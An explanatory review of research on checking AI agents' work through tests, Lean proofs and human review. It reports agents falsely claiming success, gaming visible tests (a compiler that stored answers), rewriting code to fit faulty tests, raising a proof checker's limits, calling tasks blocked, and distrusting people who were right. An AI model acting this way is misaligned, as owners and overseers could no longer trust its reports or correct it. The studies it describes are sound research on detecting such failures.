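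In a second set of 1,879 failed runs, coding agents attempted everyday tasks in simulated apps and recorded success or failure at the end. They recorded success in 76 per cent of these runs. This figure excludes runs that ended without a record and two agent designs that always record success when they finish. Agents falsely reported success more often when they failed the easiest tasks (88 per cent of failures) than when they failed the hardest (70 per cent). Typically, the agent looked up information in an app, changed nothing, and declared the task complete.

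These agents could have queried the apps again before they reported, so lack of access to the evidence does not fully explain their failure. Longer reasoning did not prevent false reports either. Among the customer-service agents, a model trained to reason at length had the highest rate of false reports, at 79 per cent of its failures. In its reasoning, it tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

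Other AI models that read the records were poor at spotting the false reports. Given one false and one true report of success from the customer-service runs, the best model picked out the false one 64 per cent of the time. Giving the models a full description of the task did not help. They tended to take confident language as a sign that the task was complete. A simple statistical program that counts words did better, at 83 per cent. If people reviewed the tenth of runs that this program ranked most suspicious, they would catch 72 per cent of the false reports, compared with 13 per cent if they used the best AI model's ranking.

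However, about half of the runs the program flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani moved it from airline to retail tasks without retraining. It also recognises patterns in the text without reading the database, so an owner who needs to know whether a refund went through still has to check the account.

### When the outside information is wrong

Outside information helps only if it is correct, and software tests often contain mistakes. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model revises its code in response to faulty tests. For 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected answers of two sample tests, so that no correct program could pass both. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed, which could be correct or faulty. The researchers used correct hidden tests to measure whether the program worked.

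Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68.9 per cent of the problems at the first attempt but only 51.2 per cent after eight revisions. It had improved as it revised when the tests were correct. GPT-5 dropped from 82.4 to 71.4 per cent after one revision but recovered to 78.1 per cent by the end, because it often undid a mistaken change when the next correct test contradicted it.

One problem was to write a program that recognises prime numbers, and its description included a correct definition. The model made its program treat 2 as not prime to pass a faulty test, then added a line that treated 0 as prime to pass another. It could have concluded from the definition that the tests were wrong.

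Ordinary training on such tasks made this worse. *COBALT* counted the revisions in which a model changed its program to fit a faulty test. For Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the count rose from 229 to 855 after training that rewarded successful revisions. Adding examples with deliberately wrong feedback to the training reduced it to 85. With these examples, the model's success rate on the problems with faulty tests rose from 47.7 to 50.5 per cent over eight revisions, whereas without them it fell from 47.0 to 41.4 per cent.

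On a separate set of problems with correct tests, the model trained on wrong feedback did slightly worse, at 37.4 per cent against 38.0. The researchers suspect that it had become too reluctant to act on feedback about hard problems. A difference of 0.6 points is weak evidence, and the other model they trained this way improved. But an agent that learns to doubt faulty tests could also learn to doubt a person who is right, which is a real risk for overseers. Agents in the AI Village refused to believe people who correctly told them that a document did not exist.

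## When is an automatic test enough?

An automatic test is enough when passing it means reaching the true goal. Checking a mathematical proof comes closest to this, and agents have done very well in mathematics with little supervision. Most software tests cover only part of what the owner wants, so an agent that passes them may have done only that part.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used it to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents took 11 days, and the only mathematical help people gave was occasionally telling them which result to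 finish next.

Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used a platform that kept a shared map of all the statements and showed which ones still needed proofs. The platform broke the goal into thousands of small targets, each with its own automatic check. A false statement could have wasted days of work, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. They caught several false ones.

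Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team checked the finished proof. The platform had verified each theorem's proof separately, assuming that the statements the proof relied on were true. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, then built them as a single project that would fail if any step rested on an extra assumption or an unproved placeholder. One outside tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem, and another, written independently of Lean's own checker, accepted every step. The easiest way for an agent to pass a check like this is to do the work.

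However, the check the agents passed covers only correctness, and it did not require them to produce a readable library. Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic also published, is that the proof would fail most of the mechanical entry rules of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. About two in five theorem statements in the files repeat another word for word. When the team moved the proof to a newer version of Lean, 19 per cent of the files needed individual repairs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, still considers such machine-written proofs robust enough to build on. But The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

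OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 had more mixed results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes 722 papers by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction needed by the other two.

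About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn papers did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Lean would have caught a sign error in a fully formalised argument. But the three papers shared one mistake, so they count as a single case and can't show how much more reliable the papers with code are.

Lean also verifies only what the code states. Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that 290 theorems in the release came with code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, a finding highlighted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with verified code could easily assume that it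 covered the main theorem. A proof can therefore compile and still fail expert review. Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says nobody had yet done this systematically for the release. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a large formalisation effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

AI research can also have a measurable target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced these faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had no such measure and did much worse, though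 the two projects differ in many other ways. A deception score is still a proxy, so a lower score doesn't guarantee that a model has become more honest in general.

### What passing the visible tests can hide

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test results overstate the quality of software. Agents built 30 programs, ranging from a data-format reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A second set, hidden from the agents, tested the same features in combination, as real users would use them.

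For a database, the visible tests tried joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately. A held-out test could require all three in a single query. The specification already called for such combinations, and the researchers had a reference version of each program that passed both sets. They define the gap as

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. The table shows four of the programs.

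| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with features that worked only separately | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler, early version | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, version finally chosen | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

A C compiler translates C code into instructions that a computer can run. Instead of translating code, the version in the third row looked up answers in a table, where the agent had stored the correct output for each visible test program. The agent had written a real compiler earlier in the same run, but the software chose between versions using only the visible score. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Failures like the database's, where each feature worked alone but not with the others, were much more common.

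The compiler in the last row came from a separate project, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 186,000 lines of code under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed every test in a set of more than 900 programs that developers use to test commercial compilers. Nearly all its failures on the held-out tests came from accepting invalid code, such as a call that gives three inputs to a function that takes two. The programs in the set tested only whether valid code ran correctly, so they could not reveal this fault.

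Across about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their held-out scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but none eliminated them. Large gaps were more common in longer programs, with the 90th-percentile gap growing by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation in gaps, because some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

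Part of this growth is probably because the longer programs had fewer tests per line. The short programs had 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, although the long ones were about nine times the size, so the number of tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one. The result applies most directly to owners who give an agent bigger jobs without writing more tests.

The gap that Zhao and colleagues call a measure of reward hacking also includes failures that involve no gaming. A test that combines three features fails if any one of them is faulty. If each feature works 97 per cent of the time and faults are independent, all three work together only 91 per cent of the time, a gap of six points without any gaming. The agent may also be unable to make the features work together. The gap shows how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work, but an owner needs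 other evidence to find out why.

Giving agents more time did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. In an earlier study, included as an appendix, the same researchers found a similar pattern when agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The public test timed the code by itself, while the private one timed a complete training job that used it. The share of tasks that improved on the public test was 26 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the private one after 10 steps, and 58 points higher after 100.

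In the earlier study, the agents also reviewed their own progress for signs of reward hacking. When they did so after every improvement in the public score, the share of hacked tasks fell from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent on the graphics tasks, but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent on a second set, which involved problems such as scheduling and packing.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Held-out tests still check only what somebody has written a test for. Software maintainers also care whether they can read the new code and change it later. The evaluator METR has compared test results with human judgements of whether a change was good enough to add to a project.

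In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38 per cent of attempts. METR's staff examined 15 of its solutions, one per task, and judged none ready to use. The table gives the percentage of solutions with each problem.

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed the tests (4) |
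|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Faults of formatting or typing | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Solutions that passed the tests were much more likely to do the main job correctly, but they had nearly as many other problems as those that failed. Four solutions are too few for precise figures. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, while the original developers needed 1.3 hours for a typical task.

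METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) was a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that uses automatic tests to score solutions to 500 real software problems. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to code) by five AI models. They were not told whether a patch came from a model or a person.

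To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with a rate of 34 per cent would score 50. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to add to the project. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests.

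Maintainers rejected patches because the code was verbose, broke the project's conventions, damaged other parts of the program, or did not solve the problem. The last reason shows that the tests sometimes missed faults even in what they were meant to check. In patches from later Claude models, a larger share of the remaining faults concerned code quality rather than whether the patch worked.

The difference matters for estimates of how long a job an agent can do. METR calculated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. This was about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if it means being accepted by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

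METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the work. The newest model dates from 2025, and later models may well do better. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic tools. Still, treating the benchmark score as the share of problems an agent could solve unaided would have been far too optimistic.

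### Why effort moves to the measured part

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), an economics paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models this problem using a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect their curiosity and creative thinking. When measured work earns a bonus, the worker gives up potential earnings by spending time on anything else.

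Suppose a programmer spends t₁ hours on features that the tests measure and t₂ hours on upkeep that they do not, such as documentation. With a bonus of b for each measured hour, the programmer's satisfaction is

b × t₁ + 6(t₁ + t₂) − ½(t₁² + t₂²) − ½ × t₁ × t₂

The second term represents interest in the work for its own sake, and the others represent tiredness, including the way each task leaves less energy for the other. Satisfaction is highest when t₁ = 4 + 4b/3 and t₂ = 4 − 2b/3. Suppose also that the program is worth t₁ × t₂ to the employer, because neither features nor upkeep has any value without the other. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Holmström and Milgrom.

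| Bonus | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the programmer works more. A larger one mostly moves effort away from upkeep, and the program loses value while the measured work keeps growing. Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker cares only about the total amount of work, not how it is divided.

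An AI agent's training reward works like a worker's bonus, and its step limit works like a worker's limited time. The training reward may explain part of METR's 2025 result. The agent couldn't see the tests, so it wasn't aiming at them directly, but METR notes that developers increasingly train models on automatically scored tasks. The comparison is weakest on interest in the work, which leads people to do some things that are neither measured nor rewarded. How much unmeasured work an AI agent does depends on its instructions and what else it learned in training.

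Longer tasks make the problem worse because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. A program with 10 features has 45 pairs that might have to work together, and one with 50 features has 1,225. If the owner writes one test per feature, all of these pairs go untested, so the larger program has about 27 times as many places where a fault could go unnoticed.

Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving easy-to-measure tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. An owner could likewise let an agent work alone on jobs that the tests cover completely, and supervise it on the rest. At the online shop, an agent could safely convert prices between currencies on its own, but a person would supervise the redesign of the checkout.

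### Improving the tests

The most obvious remedy is to write more tests. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features and kept the held-out tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for one database and barely changed on several other tasks. For the C compiler it rose by 25 points, because the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code. They conclude that extra tests help an agent that has the skill but had not been told what to do, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

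Adding tests also raises the chance that one of them is faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from real projects can reject valid solutions, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. METR found few such cases in its sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on one of them. The *COBALT* experiments showed that an agent can make good code worse by revising it to satisfy a faulty test.

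Held-out tests are better for checking whether success on visible tests is real, and they exposed the stored-answer compiler immediately. They take more work to prepare. SpecBench needed an average of 93 per program, plus a reference version to prove that a correct program could pass them. Running the experiments cost about $39,000. Held-out tests also cover only a sample of possible uses, and Zhao and colleagues cite the EvilGenie benchmark, on which AI judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did.

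Held-out tests lose value when an owner uses them repeatedly to choose between versions. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a program, each of which would pass 90 per cent of all possible tests. If the owner runs 100 held-out tests on each and the results vary independently, the best version will typically score about 95 per cent by luck. The owner needs a fresh set of tests to show that the best version is no better than the others. If the agent also sees the scores, it can begin to optimise for them.

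A property check replaces a list of examples with a rule that must hold for every input. A computer can test the rule on thousands of generated cases. At the shop, for instance, the amount charged must always equal the prices in the basket plus delivery, minus any discount. Storing answers would not help an agent pass, because the cases are new each time. A Lean proof establishes the rule for all cases at once, so the evidence for property checks is strongest in mathematics.

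Stating the right rule is difficult. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but no one-line rule captures whether customers find a checkout easy to use. In the 38 or so cases that Xena found, the computer checked a rule other than the main one. Full proofs can also take a lot of computation to check. Building the Fermat proof takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, and agents produced about six billion tokens of output to write it.

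The owner can also change the tests periodically so that an agent, or the developers who train it, cannot keep optimising the same ones. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, replacing an incomplete target at the right moment keeps utility from falling far. The software company Tessl reports that design flaws in SWE-bench Verified now limit its use as a measure of progress at the frontier, which suggests that even a good benchmark becomes less useful over time. Neither source compared agents under changing tests with agents under fixed ones.

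Each new set of tests takes work to write and can contain new mistakes. It also makes progress harder to follow. If an agent's score falls from 90 to 80 per cent in the week the tests change, the owner can't tell whether the agent got worse or the new tests are harder. Keeping some old tests would help the owner tell, but the agent could go on optimising for those.

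## What does human review correct, and what does it leave unchanged?

Human review reliably corrects faults that a reviewer can name and an agent can check off. It is much less effective at correcting faults of judgement, such as a badly chosen design, even when the reviewer points them out. A reviewer's answer that would save a task at the start may also be of little use near the end.

### Where a person can step in

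*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets a person step in at every stage of an agent's work. The table applies the main options to the online shop.

| Point | What the owner could catch | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the plan | The agent intends to bring back guest accounts | Many problems appear only once the work begins |
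| Answering the agent's questions | Foreign cards have to work too | Each question interrupts, and the agent has to notice that it lacks something |
| Approving single actions | The agent is about to email every customer | The agent waits, and later consequences are hard to see |
| Redirecting in mid-run | The agent is redesigning the search page instead of the checkout | Somebody has to watch |
| Reviewing the finished work | The new code is too tangled to maintain | Reading takes a long time, and the agent may have to redo days of work |

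Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the prototype for an hour each. The participants had the agent simultaneously order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices. They often edited its plans before it started, usually to add personal preferences. Correcting a misunderstanding takes little effort at this stage, but neither the user nor the agent can foresee everything. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured necessary details in database tasks and counted how many of these gaps an agent asked about. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent when it had just the task description.

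To decide which actions need approval, the developers of Magentic-UI label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent must ask before it uploads a file but can scroll freely, and a language model decides doubtful cases such as clicking a button. Participants wanted to approve payments, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a basket. A more basic problem, raised in *From Control to Foresight* (2026), is that people who can't see what an action will lead to make short-sighted decisions about it. The shop's owner might approve a harmless-looking change to the customer database that makes old orders unreadable a week later.

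People who watched the agent caught mistakes such as reading Monday's prices when they had asked for a weekend. But one participant said that watching all the time "defeats the whole purpose". The agent also did not always follow a changed plan. Checks of the finished work were uneven. One person noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but decided that was good enough. Another saw that the aquarium's prices came from an unofficial website but trusted them anyway. The study had no comparison group, so it illustrates these problems without measuring them.

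### An expert reviews a verified proof

*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes in detail what a thorough review can change. (In Lean, "sorry" marks an unproved step.) Ilin and Nugent had agents write a Lean proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem and then revise it after an expert's review. The theorem concerns cohomology groups, which record the obstacles to combining local information about a space into information about the whole. For a certain class of spaces, every group numbered above the space's dimension is zero.

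The researchers wrote the theorem statement themselves, using only definitions already in Mathlib, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could not make the theorem trivial by redefining its terms. They also gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. After nine active days, with some instructions from the researchers and help from another proving system on smaller steps, it completed a proof that Lean accepted.

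One episode in those nine days shows how effective a short correction can be. Lean stops checking a proof that exceeds a set limit on computation. When some proofs exceeded this limit, the agent first raised it. Over several days, the agent moved the limit between the default of 200,000 units and 12.8 million, 64 times as much, and the project still did not compile reliably. The agent stopped changing the limit only when one of the researchers told it to keep optimising until everything compiled within the default. Removing the raised limits increased the number of unproved steps from 3 to 24. The agent recovered by storing some results for reuse and splitting long proofs into smaller, named ones.

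An agent that judged its progress by the number of unproved steps would have had little reason to make this change, because the number rose eightfold before it fell. The correction took one sentence, and the agent could check whether it had complied by compiling the project.

One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the roughly 5,000 lines of code as a contribution to a shared library. The researchers turned the review into a checklist. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through it for two weeks, and the same expert reviewed the result.

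| Subject of the review | First version | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| File structure | Confusing names and no clear order | Fixed |
| Theorem statements | Mostly too narrow to reuse | The agents made every change the expert had specified but found no others |
| Interface (general results that spare users the raw definitions) | Missing | Partly fixed, but bloated |
| Proofs | Long and hard to read | Better, but uneven |
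| Definitions | Dozens of narrow and often unnecessary ones | No noticeable improvement |

Of the 62 definitions the agents made, the expert considered only one well done, and the agent had probably copied its design from a similar definition in Mathlib. Some of the others were merely pointless, such as a new name for the statement that one number is smaller than a space's dimension. Others would cause trouble later. One duplicated an existing Mathlib definition under a misleading name. Another covered only the kind of object this proof needed, so a mathematician working with other kinds would have to define the construction again and prove how the two versions correspond.

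The agents were much better at generalising theorems. They had proved several results only for a special case, and they extended every one the expert listed, even when this required large changes elsewhere. The expert had also asked them to look for similar cases themselves, but they came up with only a few artificial changes. For the interface to cohomology, they created the file the expert had asked for, which made later proofs much cleaner. But they added a new result whenever a proof needed one, until the file had almost 800 lines. They did much better with the dimension of a space, a simpler concept.

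Ilin and Nugent attribute the difference to whether an agent can tell when it has finished. It can confirm that it has renamed a file or generalised a theorem, but it cannot confirm from the files that a definition is good, because a good definition is one that suits work nobody has done yet. The agent that edited sign-up pages in Park and Choi's experiment had a similar difficulty because it could not observe visitors. Since review after the fact did not improve the definitions, it might work better for an expert to choose them before the agent starts, though Ilin and Nugent did not test this.

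The agents also tended to declare a task blocked or to blame a gap in Mathlib, so the researchers forbade them to say they were blocked. This rule was reasonable for a theorem with a known proof, but on a task that may be impossible, it would leave the agent no way to report that. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also lacked a way to do so.

This was one project with one reviewer, who was also an author and knew which version was which. The figure of 61 out of 62 is therefore one person's judgement by the strict standards of a shared library. No other agents spent the same two weeks revising the code without a review, so the general improvement in the proofs may partly reflect extra work. The changes the expert requested are easier to credit to the review. Ilin and Nugent claim only that passing Lean's checker is an incomplete measure of quality. A single case is enough to show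 that, but not how often agents fail to improve their definitions or whether a differently worded review would have worked. The researchers have published both reviews and the agents' logs, so other experts can judge for themselves.

### Does a person's help improve the result?

Experiments that compare agents with and without help often find that help improves results, but many use a language model to play the person. Mozannar and colleagues tested an agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require web browsing, reading files and running code. The agent answered 30.3 per cent correctly alone and 51.9 per cent with a user simulated by a language model, which had a human-written plan for solving each question. The agent asked for help on only 10 per cent of the questions.

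These figures may understate the human effort required, because the simulated user also commented on the agent's plans and gave the final answer itself on 18 per cent of the questions. Up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained could therefore have come from the user's own answers. A second simulated user, which had no such plan but ran on a stronger model than the agent, raised the score to 42.6 per cent. Neither result shows how much of a real person's time the gain would take.

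*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents working with simulated and real people on three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data. With simulated users, the teams finished fewer jobs within the 30-step limit than agents working alone, but their finished work was often better. On travel planning, an agent based on GPT-4o finished 87 per cent of jobs alone, with an average quality of 0.59 out of 1. In a team, the best version of the agent finished 74 per cent, with an average of 0.67. If unfinished jobs count as zero, the team averages 0.49 and the agent alone 0.52, so the help made the overall result slightly worse. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 0.64 for the team and 0.57 for the agent alone.

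Ninety-nine real people then took part in 150 sessions with the GPT-4o agent, 50 for each task, and every session produced a finished result. These results were compared with the work of an agent that received only the original request.

| Task | Share of cases in which users preferred the team's result | 95 per cent confidence interval | Satisfaction with the collaboration, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
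| Travel plan | 86% | 76–96% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62–86% | 4.06 |
| Discussion of earlier research | 66% | 53–79% | 3.06 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the perfect completion rate to the participants, who made sure the work got done. The teams averaged about 42 actions per session, so their work involved much more than occasional approval. People were least satisfied with the research task, where they had firm views about which papers belonged together and often had to direct the agent step by step. The agent communicated badly in 65 per cent of sessions, for instance by not telling the user what it was doing. These models date from 2024, and current ones may need less direction.

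*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao, where 647 customer-service workers handled 680,676 chats in August 2024. Taobao's owner, Alibaba, randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that dealt with standard problems, while they continued to answer other customers themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

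With the agent, chats were shorter on average and customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats the agent was allowed to handle. Human takeovers maintained service quality when monitoring software called in a worker because the problem was beyond the agent's ability, but they were less effective when it did so because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, workers wrote fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer became too annoyed, did better.

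Alibaba assigned the agent at random, but the reasons for takeovers were not random, so frustrated customers may also have had harder problems. Pay may also have mattered, because Alibaba paid workers only by volume for these chats but by both volume and quality for others. Under Holmström and Milgrom's model, this would draw effort away from rescuing chats that had gone wrong. The supervising workers did give more attention to the customers the agent could not serve.

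### Can agents tell when to ask?

An agent that asks questions at the right moment could need much less supervision. In the full *HiL-Bench* experiment, each of 300 tasks had three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold or two contradictory requirements, and an agent had to resolve all of them to pass. A language model played the human colleague and answered only questions that addressed one of the gaps. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

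| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |

The models could do most of the tasks but often did not ask for the information they needed. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks and filled the rest with assumptions. The test is deliberately severe, since one missed gap fails the whole task. The habit seems correctable. When Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for relevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

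Asking more questions does not necessarily help an agent more. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from 285 tasks and again simulated the user. On 100 tasks that involved software tools, being able to ask questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 47 to 78 per cent, compared with 100 per cent when the instructions were complete. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions. Sonnet asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told to interrupt only if it would otherwise get something wrong. With fewer questions, its gain in completed parts of the tasks fell by about a third, from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

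Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested when an answer is most useful in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by supplying the missing information at fixed points in a run, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied 90% of the way through | At 50% | At 10% | From the start |
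|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, in short tool tasks | 40 | 39 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| The data source, in short tool tasks | 33 | 25 | 36 | 46 | 57 |
| The goal, in code repair | 46 | 71 | 67 | 86 | 83 |
| The data source, in code repair | 63 | 75 | 79 | 100 | 83 |

In the tool tasks, explaining the goal helped almost as much after a tenth of the work as at the start, but hardly at all halfway through. Gulati and colleagues conclude that giving an agent information after the midpoint is worse than giving it none. Their results for code repair contradict this. Even very late answers helped there, possibly because an agent can still rewrite its code. Each result covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. Early answers were clearly better, but a late answer is still worth giving to a coding agent.

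Agents that could choose when to ask tended to ask late. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A person who runs several agents also has to divide attention between them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records for missing information, ask a shared human, or continue with work that does not depend on the answer. If p is the probability that the records contain the information, and α the probability that one search finds it there, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

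q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p and α are both one half, the first search succeeds 25 per cent of the time, the second 17 per cent, the third 10 per cent and the fourth less than 6 per cent. Eventually, asking a question is better than searching again. In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can also do better by asking early, because it can carry on with that work while it waits for an answer. The best order for the person to answer questions in depends on all the questions waiting, so no agent can work it out from its own task alone.

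In 864 artificial cases, a scheduling rule based on this model reduced the total cost of delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial where AI agents made purchases and a human gave scripted answers. In the model, the person always answers correctly. A busy manager may misread a question or not know the answer, and none of these studies of agents asking questions tested the effect of such errors or gaps in knowledge.

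### From comments to lasting guidance

A correction is more useful if the agent also applies it to later jobs. After the episode with Lean's limit, Ilin and Nugent kept a permanent rule against raising it. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a tool that stores such rules routinely. The tool shows an agent's plans, emails and code in a browser, where the user can edit them and give a reason for each change. It saves the reasons in a file that the agent reads in later runs. In one demonstration, a user asked for a lighter tone with emoji in a reply, and the agent used that style in its next email without a reminder.

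Zhuang and colleagues give three demonstrations but no controlled study, so they show only that the mechanism can work. A stored preference can also be applied too broadly. A user who wants emoji in a note to a colleague may not want them in a reply to a customer's complaint. The tool lets users inspect and edit the file, which is a useful protection because agents can keep relying on mistaken notes, as one in the AI Village did for a long time with its notes about interface faults.

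*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) turns people's comments on an agent's behaviour into metrics. People look through records of the agent's runs and comment freely, spending less than five minutes on each run. A language model splits each comment into separate points and links each point to what the agent did. Another model groups similar points into a metric, such as whether the agent uses the right buttons and menus, with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. An AI judge can then rate new runs on each metric as good, bad or not applicable.

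The method checks its metrics with two measures:

coverage = points in the comments that match a rating / all points in the comments

redundancy = ratings that match no point in the comments / all ratings

Suppose a user praises an agent for finding a recipe quickly but complains that the recipe has no chicken. If the judge gives four ratings and only the one about the missing chicken matches the user's feedback, coverage is 50 per cent and redundancy is 75 per cent. The software tries different numbers of metrics, keeps the sets with nearly the highest coverage, and picks the least redundant one.

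Zhu and colleagues used the metrics to improve an agent at Baba-Is-AI, a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules. Before each of three stages, people commented on 18 runs from 6 of the game's 40 tasks, a job that would take at most an hour and a half. A language model then rewrote the agent's instructions to raise its scores on the metrics. The success rate across all 40 tasks improved by about 20 per cent, although nobody had optimised for it directly. This is a good result for a few hours of comments, but the commenters were five of the paper's authors, and the test covered only one game.

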